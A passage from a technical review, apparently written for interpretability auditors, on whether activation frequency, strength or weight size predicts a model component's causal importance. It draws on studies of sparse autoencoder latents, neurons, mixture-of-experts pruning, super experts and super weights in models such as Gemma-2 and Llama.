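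They also produced it in a small experiment with four synthetic features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When one of the 5% features could occur only alongside the 25% feature, the latent for the 25% feature stopped firing wherever the 5% feature was present. That latent would fire on 20% of inputs, although its feature was present on 25%.

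The same thing happens in language models. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, and it classifies them fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's direction is about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

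To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated the latents active on the word. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on this difference. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant.

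An auditor who studied only latent 6510 would underestimate how often the model represents "starts with S". Ablating it on "short" would have no effect, which could suggest that the model doesn't use the feature there. Ablating latent 1085 would lead to an overestimate of that latent's own effect, because the result includes the part that belongs to the first letter. Absorption moves some of a common feature's effect into rarer latents, which is a reason to keep rare latents on the list. A latent that seems to track deception could likewise fail to fire on kinds of deception that are specific enough to have their own latents.

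Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their absorption rate counts the words on which three things hold:

- a probe correctly detects the first letter;
- the main latents for that letter do not fire;
- the latent with the largest ablation effect is aligned with the probe and leads the next by a clear margin.

The rate is this count divided by the number of words that the probe gets right. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. It is probably an underestimate, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, later credited a modified design, the Matryoshka SAE, with substantial progress on the problem.

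A dictionary can also split a concept among several latents. In a layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". This does less harm than absorption because both latents are easy to identify, but neither one's frequency equals the overall frequency of words starting with the letter.

### The rarest latents against a random dictionary

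Even if frequency is a poor count of concepts, it could still predict how much a latent matters. Noël tested this on Gemma-2-2B by comparing 40 latents from the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary with 35 latents of similar frequency from an untrained dictionary of random directions. The estimate is the median ratio of a trained latent's ablation effect to a random latent's, taken over all pairs.

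| Measure of effect | Trained relative to random | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence per unit of edit size | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The rarest trained latents appear weaker than random directions in the first row and stronger in the second, although both rows describe the same latents and ablations. The order reverses because the edits differed in size between the two dictionaries. For the ratio to rise this much, the edits in the random dictionary must have been roughly two and a half times as large as those in the trained one.

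Edit size also rises with frequency within a trained dictionary, roughly fourfold from the rarest tenth of latents to the most frequent tenth. Once Noël accounted for edit size, frequency did not predict effect in either the trained or the random dictionary. Frequency can therefore serve as a rough proxy for edit size, but an auditor can calculate edit size directly by multiplying a latent's activation by the length of its direction.

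Auditors can use the raw divergence in the table to measure how much the latent contributed to an output at the strength with which it fired. The divergence per unit of size measures how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction, which matters more if another input could make the latent fire more strongly.

Dividing by the edit's size only partly corrects for it, because KL divergence grows with the square of the size for very small edits. Dividing by size a second time would favour the rare trained latents even more in this comparison, since their edits were smaller. It might also reveal a relationship between frequency and effect that a single division hides.

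This is one comparison by one author, on small groups of latents, and the rest of the study covers only Gemma models. Noël treats any result from a single evaluation corpus as provisional, because every mechanism that held up on 96 text sequences during the project failed on 384. The choice of which token to ablate at adds further uncertainty.

The comparison also describes typical latents, but an auditor often looks for exceptional ones. In samples of 300 latents from nine released dictionaries, Noël found that the largest effect in each sample was 33 to 464 times the median. The top 5% of latents accounted for 36 to 73% of the total effect. A ratio of medians does not show whether those few latents fire rarely or often.

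### Holding frequency fixed

In the earlier ablations of latents for tasks learned from a prompt, removing those latents and removing controls that fired equally often did unequal damage, so frequency alone did not determine effect. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a more unusual behaviour in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain everyday subjects while being steered with a latent unrelated to the question, it usually drifted off topic. Occasionally it broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8% of responses, it restarted and another language model scored its last attempt higher than its first. Without steering, it never restarted.

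McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents that might be involved in these corrections by comparing activity on answers paired with their own questions and on answers paired with the wrong ones. They also made three control sets of 26 random latents, choosing ones similar to each candidate in frequency and typical strength.

| Latents ablated | Successful self-corrections |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.8% |
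| The 26 candidates | 2.8% |
| Matched random latents | 4.2% |

The first two rows each cover about 4,900 responses, so ablating the candidates reduced successful corrections from about 185 to about 137. The increase with random latents was within the margin of error. On 20 new questions from other subjects, the model corrected itself successfully 5.0% of the time, and ablating the candidates cut that rate by 30 to 45%.

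The candidate and control sets had similar frequencies but different effects, so frequency alone can't explain the result. However, the matching is incomplete because McKenzie and colleagues measured frequency and strength on unsteered answers but ran the ablations on steered ones. During the off-topic part of steered answers that were later corrected, the candidates were 4.4 times as active as in episodes without self-correction. The controls may not have become more active in the same way, so ablating the candidates may also have been a larger edit.

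A latent can fire often enough to study and correlate with a behaviour, yet have almost no effect by itself. Miao and colleagues looked for latents that influence calibration, or how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. They discarded latents that were active on less than 0.01% of samples, then selected 300 of the rest based on correlation with correctness and estimated impact. Ablating these one at a time changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, and half of the changes fell between −0.005 and +0.028 points. Steering with the 128 most helpful latents together made calibration slightly worse.

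Miao and colleagues conclude that the signal for correctness is spread over many features. That may be right, but their measure averages over all questions, which shrinks the measured effect of latents that seldom fire. If a latent fired on 1 question in 1,000 and moved the model's confidence by 10 points each time, it would change the calibration error by only about 0.01 points. The ablations therefore show that no typical latent in the set controls calibration overall, but the latents could still matter on the questions where they fire. The study had no frequency-matched control to help determine whether they do.

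### Latents that fire on a single word

Some latents respond to one word and its close variants, so they can't fire more often than the word appears. This makes them convenient for looking for large effects at low frequency. Cho and colleagues ablated such latents in six models, using dictionaries from three families. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, the logit of the latent's own word fell significantly more than it did for control latents.

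The selected latents have directions that resemble the word's embedding, the model's input vector for the word. This could make the logit fall almost automatically, but the result also held in eight of nine comparisons with controls matched for this resemblance.

The size of the fall depended heavily on the layer's depth. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter, which cut the odds of the word by about 2% and 23% respectively. Ablating a latent in an early layer affected the layers that followed more than it affected the output.

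The readout is also narrow. Logits score the next token, so when a latent fires on "short", the logit for "short" reflects how likely the model is to repeat the word immediately, which real outputs seldom depend on. A latent could strongly affect what comes after "short" but barely change this logit, or the reverse.

The results for different kinds of words give a rough view of whether commoner words have more important latents. Cho and colleagues pooled these figures over all six models:

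| Kind of word | Frequency rank in GPT-2 | Average change in logit | Latents with a change above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function words | 50 to 500 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Numbers and digits | 500 to 5,000 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Proper nouns | 1,200 to 4,500 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 1,500 to 6,100 | −0.063 | 13% |

Ablating the latents for function words such as "the", the most common words, had a larger effect than ablating those for nouns. But ablating the latents for numbers had more than twice the effect of ablating those for function words, even though numbers are rarer, so word frequency alone does not predict which group has the larger effect. Differences in depth could explain some of the pattern, since the mix of word types may differ between layers' dictionaries.

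This experiment can't isolate the influence of frequency, because Cho and colleagues matched their controls for activation size but not for frequency. They also found that "necessary" meant different things in different dictionaries. After ablating a latent, they read the word's rank from the same layer to see whether other directions still carried the word. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of LlamaScope latents, but for only 62 to 71% of Gemma Scope latents on the Gemma-2 models.

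Even the number of single-word latents is uncertain. Noël applied the activation-based search to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, apparently with four times as much text, and found 41 to 44% as many as Cho and colleagues had reported. The reason for the difference is unknown. Noël did not dispute the ablation results.

### Latents that fire almost everywhere

Dense latents, at the other end of the scale, are active on more than a tenth of tokens. They are hard to describe from the text they fire on, and researchers had suspected that they were by-products of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested that suspicion by retraining SAEs.

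In one experiment, researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, deleted the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had about as many as before if training produced them by itself. When the researchers instead deleted the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents, the new SAE had dense latents again. The results were the same for two dictionary sizes.

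So the dense activity that the SAE captures is really present in the model's residual stream. The retraining test does not show whether later layers use this activity.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One latent might fire on 40% of tokens and the other on 50%, while the model represents the quantity on every token. The frequency of either latent would then understate how common the quantity is, and ablating one latent would remove the quantity only on tokens where it has the sign that latent represents.

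Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six kinds:

| Kind | What it tracks | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Steering |
| Nullspace | Parts of the residual stream with little direct effect on logits | Weights and ablation |
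| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Weights |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Similarity of directions |

Interventions support only two of the six kinds. For the other four, it is still an inference that the model uses the latents as their labels suggest. The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

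In Sun and colleagues' steering experiments on context-binding latents, pushing the model towards one latent of a pair often moved its writing towards the topic that latent had accompanied earlier in the same text. For the most effective pairs, a language model judge could usually identify which topic the new writing matched, and it labelled only 2 to 5% of cases unclear. When the judge was instead shown examples of the latents firing in other texts, it labelled 53 to 80% of cases unclear. These latents affect the output, but an auditor who looked for a fixed meaning across a corpus would probably miss what they do.

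### Changing the uncertainty without changing the answer

Ablating a nullspace latent can seem to have no effect because of the readout. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, and the directions in that vector that contribute very little to the product make up the approximate nullspace. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 1 in 200 latents were strongly aligned with this nullspace, but those latents accounted for 40% of the dense latents.

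A component in the nullspace can affect the output indirectly, because the model divides the final vector by its length before computing the logits. Suppose, for example, that the vector has two coordinates, 3 and 4, and only the first directly affects the logits. The vector's length is 5, so the first coordinate becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If the matrix multiplies this by 5 to get the difference between two tokens' logits, the difference is 3 and the favoured token has a probability of 95.3%.

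Ablating the second coordinate reduces the length to 3, so the first coordinate becomes 1 after rescaling and the difference in logits rises to 5. The model gives the same answer with more confidence. The favoured token's probability rises to 99.3%, and the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, falls from 0.19 to 0.04 nats.

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the real model. The combined activity of one pair of nullspace latents correlated strongly with output entropy, and ablating the pair lowered the entropy. When they held the rescaling factor fixed and repeated the ablation, entropy changed much less, as the mechanism predicts. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

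An auditor who checked only whether the model's top answer changed could wrongly dismiss the pair that changed the output distribution. Measuring the whole distribution, for example with KL divergence, would detect the change. Whether the change matters depends on the behaviour under audit, but it could matter a lot if a safeguard relies on the model's confidence.

### Should frequent latents count for more?

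Frequency also affects how researchers judge a dictionary as a whole. A common method is to have a language model describe each latent, score how well the description predicts when the latent fires, and average the scores over a random sample of latents. Smith and colleagues argue that this average can mislead because a few very frequent latents that nobody can interpret barely lower it. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

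Weighting latents by how often they fire can change the average score a lot. For example, a dictionary might have 990 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have a score of 0.9, plus 10 that each fire on 30% of tokens and have a score of 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.89. But about four latents are active on a typical token, and three of them are among the 10 that are hard to interpret. Weighting by frequency gives 0.37, which better summarizes how much of the activity on that token the descriptions explain.

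For an audit, the weighted score has the same weakness as an average effect. A latent that fired on 1 token in 50,000 would contribute about 0.0005% of the total weight in this example, so its description could be completely wrong without visibly changing the score. The weights also depend on the corpus. When Smith and colleagues scored dictionaries on chat data, latents common in chat counted for more, and the team found the scores hard to interpret because they varied so much with the dataset.

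## How often a neuron or expert is active, and how selective it is

SAE latents belong to a separately trained dictionary, but the same question arises for the parts a model is actually built from: its neurons and, in some models, larger sub-networks called experts. Discussions of these parts often run three quantities together. Activation frequency is how often a unit is active. Strength is how large its activation is, usually averaged over inputs. Selectivity is how far its activity is confined to one class of input, and a standard index for it is

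selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and *r* is its mean activation on everything else. Here are three invented units, on data with ten equally common classes:

| Unit | Activation | Frequency | Mean strength | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 on every input | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 10 on one class, 0 elsewhere | 10% | 1 | 1 |
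| R | 1 on one class, 0 elsewhere | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |

P and Q have the same strength but differ in everything else. Q and R differ only in strength.

Frequency is barely defined for many neurons. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, but a neuron in a modern language model usually has some nonzero activation on every token, so its frequency depends almost entirely on the threshold for counting it as active. Researchers therefore tend to rank neurons by how strongly they activate, and a result about "highly active" neurons usually can't be used to tell how often they are active.

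### Selective units in image networks

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They trained image classifiers, computed each unit's selectivity for the image classes, and removed units by clamping their activity to a fixed value. Selectivity poorly predicted the resulting loss of accuracy.

Matthew Leavitt and Morcos followed this up in 2020 by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%, and another network lost only about 2% when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. So a network can learn to do without selective units, although a network trained without this term might still use the ones it has.

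Both experiments measured average accuracy over all classes, which hides damage to any one class. If a dataset has 1,000 classes and removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of them from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. In 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity was a poor predictor of overall damage, but when they looked at individual classes, they found that it was a good predictor of how much a unit mattered to particular ones.

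### Neurons that matter for rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They mean-ablated neurons in the last layer one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation with its average over a reference set. They scored each neuron by the average absolute change in the model's loss, measured separately on rare and more common tokens. They discarded the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and counted the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare.

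On common tokens, influence fell by roughly the same factor with each tenfold step down the ranking. On rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had far more influence than this pattern would predict. An auditor who measured average effects on ordinary text would see mostly the common-token pattern and could miss these neurons.

Because the score measures absolute change, it doesn't distinguish neurons that improve rare-token predictions from neurons that worsen them. It can also miss neurons the model depends on, because mean-ablation barely changes an activation that is strong but steady. If a neuron's average activation is 5 and its activation on some token is 5.1, ablation changes it by only 0.1, however much the model depends on the remaining 5.

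The experiment also selects neurons by their effect, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found them from their activity. Capturing 95% of the variance in their activity took 72 to 81% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 82 to 90% for random groups. This is a modest sign that the selected neurons act together, but it would not be enough to identify them.

### Ninety neurons that a model cannot do without

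*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that activity can predict importance. It uses "neuron" broadly, for any single row or column of the model's attention and feed-forward matrices. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.2 million neurons.

They ran each model on just four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a non-English language. For each prompt, they averaged every neuron's absolute activation over the tokens the model generated and kept the fraction with the highest averages in each matrix. They then ranked the neurons kept on all four prompts and zeroed growing shares of the list while testing the model. "Keystone neurons" are the small set at the top of the list whose removal makes the model collapse.

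In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this set has 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Ji and colleagues ran a long list of controls on this model:

| Change to the model | Neurons | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Zero the keystone neurons | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero random neurons | 90 | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
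| Zero the neurons with the largest weights | 90 | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| Zero random neurons | 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Zero random neurons | 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fix the keystone neurons at their mean activation | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swap each for a random neuron from the same matrix | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It took 1,600 times as many random neurons to cause the same collapse. Fixing the neurons at a realistic average also broke the model, as the last two rows show, so the collapse doesn't happen just because zero is an unnatural value for a neuron that is always strongly active. Random ablation confined to one type of matrix at a time did little damage, so the location of the neurons doesn't explain the result either. The set is also stable. When the team repeated the search with five non-overlapping groups of prompts, the resulting sets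 for this model overlapped by 97% on average, and the lowest figure for any model was 74%.

Random sets were less harmless in some other models. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B cut its mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%.

### Why this does not rescue frequency

This is a strong result, but the ranking uses strength rather than frequency, and nearly all of these neurons are active to some degree on every token.

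It also concerns only the extreme end of the ranking. No control removed the next 90 neurons on the list, or 90 from the middle, so we don't know whether strength predicts anything about the remaining 1.2 million. This matters for audits because an auditor's list of suspect features will rarely consist of the most active 0.007%.

The ablation also removes all 90 neurons together. Removing just one or two of them might cause nearly all the damage, which is plausible given that other researchers have found single weights whose removal is catastrophic. Or no neuron might matter much alone. In either case, we could infer little about an individual neuron in the set from its high rank.

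The general-knowledge questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model has stopped giving recognisable answers at all. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on everything without its keystone neurons, but much of its ability to predict text evidently survived. Its perplexity on web text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while removing random neurons raised it to 17.2.

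An ablation that makes the whole model collapse is almost worthless as evidence about a particular behaviour. Ablating the keystone neurons leaves the model unable to answer questions, so they would appear necessary for deception, but also for honesty and arithmetic. To link a component to deception specifically, the auditor needs some other behaviour that survives the ablation.

In their one test of a more specific behaviour, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify unsafe content. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8% when they updated only the weights of the keystone neurons, but to only 75.7% when they updated all the weights. Small changes to these neurons can therefore alter a particular skill. But Ji and colleagues did not fine-tune an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so the gain may come from changing few weights rather than from changing these ones.

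### When frequency is exact

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its usual block of neurons with a set of smaller networks, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs only the top few, and adds up their outputs *f*, weighted by its scores *g*:

layer output = *g*₁*f*₁ + *g*₂*f*₂ + …

An expert either runs on a token or doesn't, so its activation frequency can be measured without choosing a threshold. But developers directly influence that frequency. If a model runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, the average expert runs on 12.5% of tokens regardless of what the experts compute, and training usually includes a term that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. Use is still very uneven in practice, so engineers who want a smaller model have long been tempted to delete the least-used experts.

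Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, estimate the damage from deleting an expert by adding up the size of its weighted output over all the tokens on which it runs:

damage ≈ (number of tokens) × (average of *g* × the size of *f* on those tokens)

This is again the product of frequency and conditional effect, with output size used as a proxy for effect. Ranking experts by use rate accounts only for frequency. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) instead scores experts by their average output size when active, deliberately ignoring frequency. Using this score to remove half the experts from two very large models reduced code generation performance by at most 2%.

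### Whether a busier expert matters more on a given token

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether an expert's use rate predicts its importance in three models. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert with the highest overall use rate and recorded the change in loss, then repeated the test, removing the active expert with the lowest rate instead. If use rate predicted importance, removing the more heavily used expert would reliably increase loss more.

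The measure was not reliable. Across 15 combinations of model and layer, the average difference ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 of its own standard deviation. Three other measures, including the size of the expert's output, were no more reliable. Engmann and colleagues counted a result only if it passed a threshold corrected for the number of tests and a second statistical test confirmed it. One of the 60 results passed the threshold, but the second test did not confirm it, so none counted.

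The experiment can't rule out a weak relationship, because its margin of error was about ±0.14. Engmann and colleagues argue that their method can detect an effect of this size, since it found one of 0.23 in the last layer of OLMoE when they ranked experts by the router's score on the token itself. That control is weak evidence, because it seems to fail the same two-test rule.

Both experts in each comparison were running on the token, so the experiment measures an expert's effect when it is running. Even if that effect is unrelated to how often the expert runs, an expert that runs more often will tend to have a larger average effect across all tokens. But an expert's frequent use doesn't show that it mattered on a particular token.

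An expert's speciality can be a better guide to its causal effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with more than a thousand experts per layer, blocking one expert associated with time cut the measured probability by 33.7% on prompts about time, and blocking one associated with geography cut it by 23.2% on prompts about geography. Blocking a random expert changed nothing. Blocking two other specialised experts had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts.

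### Deleting the least-used experts

Frequency has performed poorly as a rule for choosing which experts to prune, or permanently delete. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) found that pruning by frequency did badly on most datasets and often made a model collapse when few experts remained. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules under 54 conditions, and frequency came last in 43.

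The results of Liu, Zhang and colleagues show one reason. They deleted a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B without retraining it, choosing the experts from their behaviour on either general web text or programming data. These are the model's scores on a programming test, where the full model gets 87.1%:

| Rule for keeping experts | Chosen on web text | Chosen on programming data |
| --- | --- | --- |
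| Highest use rate | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| REAP | 59.9% | 85.2% |
| Largest average output | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Deleting the experts used least often on web text destroyed the model's ability to program, probably because the experts needed for code seldom run on web text. The pruned model still scored 73.2% on multiple-choice questions, against 73.7% for the full model, so someone who ran only those tests would have concluded that the deleted experts did nothing. An auditor could miss any behaviour that is rare in their corpus for the same reason.

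Engmann and colleagues argue instead that the choice of pruning rule hardly matters because most experts are redundant. In OLMoE, removing seven of the eight experts running on a token raised the loss by no more than 0.083 nats on average at any of the earlier layers they tested. But they changed only one layer at one token, whereas pruning removes experts from every layer for every token. The table shows that the choice of rule can then make a very large difference. Averages can also obscure large increases in loss on some tokens. In OLMoE's last layer, removing seven experts hardly changed the median loss, but it raised the loss on the worst 5% of tokens by more than 2.6 nats.

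Another problem for any ranking is that the damage from removing one expert depends on which others are removed with it. Tseng and colleagues bound the damage on a token by the square of the total weighted output of the removed experts. If two removed experts each contribute an output of size 1 but never run on the same token, the bound is 1 on each token that used either. On a token where both run, the bound is (1 + 1)² = 4, twice the sum of their separate bounds. Tseng and colleagues chose the experts to delete as a set, using a record of how strongly each pair contributes together. With half the experts deleted, their method beat REAP, with an average rank of 1.58 out of 5 against 2.42.

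### Super experts

A few experts matter far more than you would probably guess from how often they are used. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts left it at 8.71, and removing random experts from the same layers also made no difference. Without the original three, the model's score on a mathematics test in reasoning mode fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached its length limit.

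Su and colleagues found these experts by looking for extreme values in their outputs. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text, where they write a huge value into the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then direct much of their attention to that token, whatever the token is. Removing the three experts eliminates about 90% of this attention.

Su and colleagues don't report how often the router picks these experts, but a use rate probably would not reveal them. The model runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, so the average expert runs on 6.25% of tokens. If a super expert always ran on the first token of a 2,048-token text and at the average rate on the rest, its use rate would be 6.30%.

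Extreme outputs alone don't show that an expert is important either. Three experts in the model's last layer also produce them, and removing those three left perplexity at 8.71. Because these experts are in the last layer, no other layer can use the extreme values they write.

Perplexity can also understate the damage. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, removing ten super experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, while the average score on five reasoning and programming tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%.

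## The size of weights and activations, and the variance a feature explains

Su and colleagues found super experts by the size of their outputs, so size might be a better guide to importance than frequency. An auditor can measure the size of a weight, the size of an activation, or the share of the variance in a layer's activations that a feature explains.

### A weight acts through its input

A weight multiplies an input, so its effect depends on both numbers. Suppose a neuron computes

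*y* = 0.5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

where *x*₁ is usually about 100 and *x*₂ is usually about 1. The first term contributes 50 and the second contributes 2. Deleting the smaller weight therefore changes the output 25 times as much as deleting the larger one.

Inputs really can be this uneven. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that a few coordinates inside large language models hold values about 100 times larger than is typical. Deleting a network's smallest weights had long been a standard way to compress it, but it fails badly on these models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Wanda that takes the input into account:

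score of weight *W*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

Here *W*ᵢⱼ connects input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the norm of input *j* over all tokens in a sample of text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Deleting the weight changes output *i* on each token by *W*ᵢⱼ times the input, and the score equals the norm of those changes. Wanda therefore gives the immediate effect of ablating a weight without running the ablation, but it doesn't measure how the change affects later layers.

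To test the score, they deleted half the weights in each model's linear layers, without retraining, and measured average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Model | Full model | Smallest weights deleted | Lowest Wanda scores deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.0% |

Wanda also compares each weight only with others that feed the same output. Some of the gain may come from this change, since it helps even when weights are ranked by size alone.

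The input term mixes frequency with strength. An input that is 10 on one token in 100 and zero elsewhere has the same ‖*X*ⱼ‖ as an input that is 1 on every token. If it is 10 on only one token in 50,000, ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is about 22 times smaller. Like a low average effect, a low Wanda score is therefore weak evidence that a weight never matters. The score also depends on the sample, which in these experiments was 128 sequences of web text.

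Later scores add gradients. *Wanda++* (2025) uses gradients computed over one region of the network at a time. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply each weight θ by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight:

WAG = −θ × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)

This score is gradient attribution applied to a weight, since it estimates to first order how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores (one in two million) brought performance close to zero on most of the tests of programming, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did less damage.

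The score was good at finding sensitive weights, but its sign was a poor predictor of whether deleting them would raise or lower the loss. A strongly negative score predicts that deleting the weight will lower the loss, yet deleting the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. A first-order estimate can easily get the direction wrong here because zeroing a weight is a large change, and the researchers zeroed many at once.

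### The super weight

In Llama-7B, one weight out of nearly seven billion matters more than thousands of others of similar or greater size. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, compared what happens without it and without the other largest weights:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
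| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the other 7,000 largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Delete the super weight but restore the large activation it creates | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight. Without the super weight, the model mostly predicts common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the full model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but when the super weight is removed, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

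The super weight is in an early layer, in the matrix that turns neuron activations into an update to the residual stream. It multiplies an unusually large input, which produces an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream. This value stays almost unchanged through later layers. Deleting the super weight cuts the value by 75%. Restoring the value with the weight still deleted recovers about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways.

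Yu and colleagues find such weights by running the model on a single prompt and looking for spikes in the matrix's inputs and outputs. If input *k* and output *j* both spike, the weight connecting them is the candidate. Like Wanda, this method relies on the product of weight and input.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested how far the finding extends. They zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose to the thousands or beyond in each, including from 13 to nearly 48,000 in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

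Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they searched the second group by weight size alone. Those models may have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find. The experiment does show that a model's largest weights can be dispensable.

A weight's relative size may be a better guide to its importance. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the largest weight in each matrix column, the set of weights that multiply the same input, by the column's median. Flagging every ratio of at least 1,000 recovers the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the models. The test is also useful in practice, since poor compression of one flagged column accounted for about 30% of the loss that one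 compression method added to Llama-2-7B. But recovering known super weights doesn't show that every weight with such a ratio is important.

A weight whose deletion badly damages a model may also be a poor one to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, and its accuracy on a science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, which is about chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. Random neurons might likewise have done as well as the keystone neurons in the fine-tuning test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

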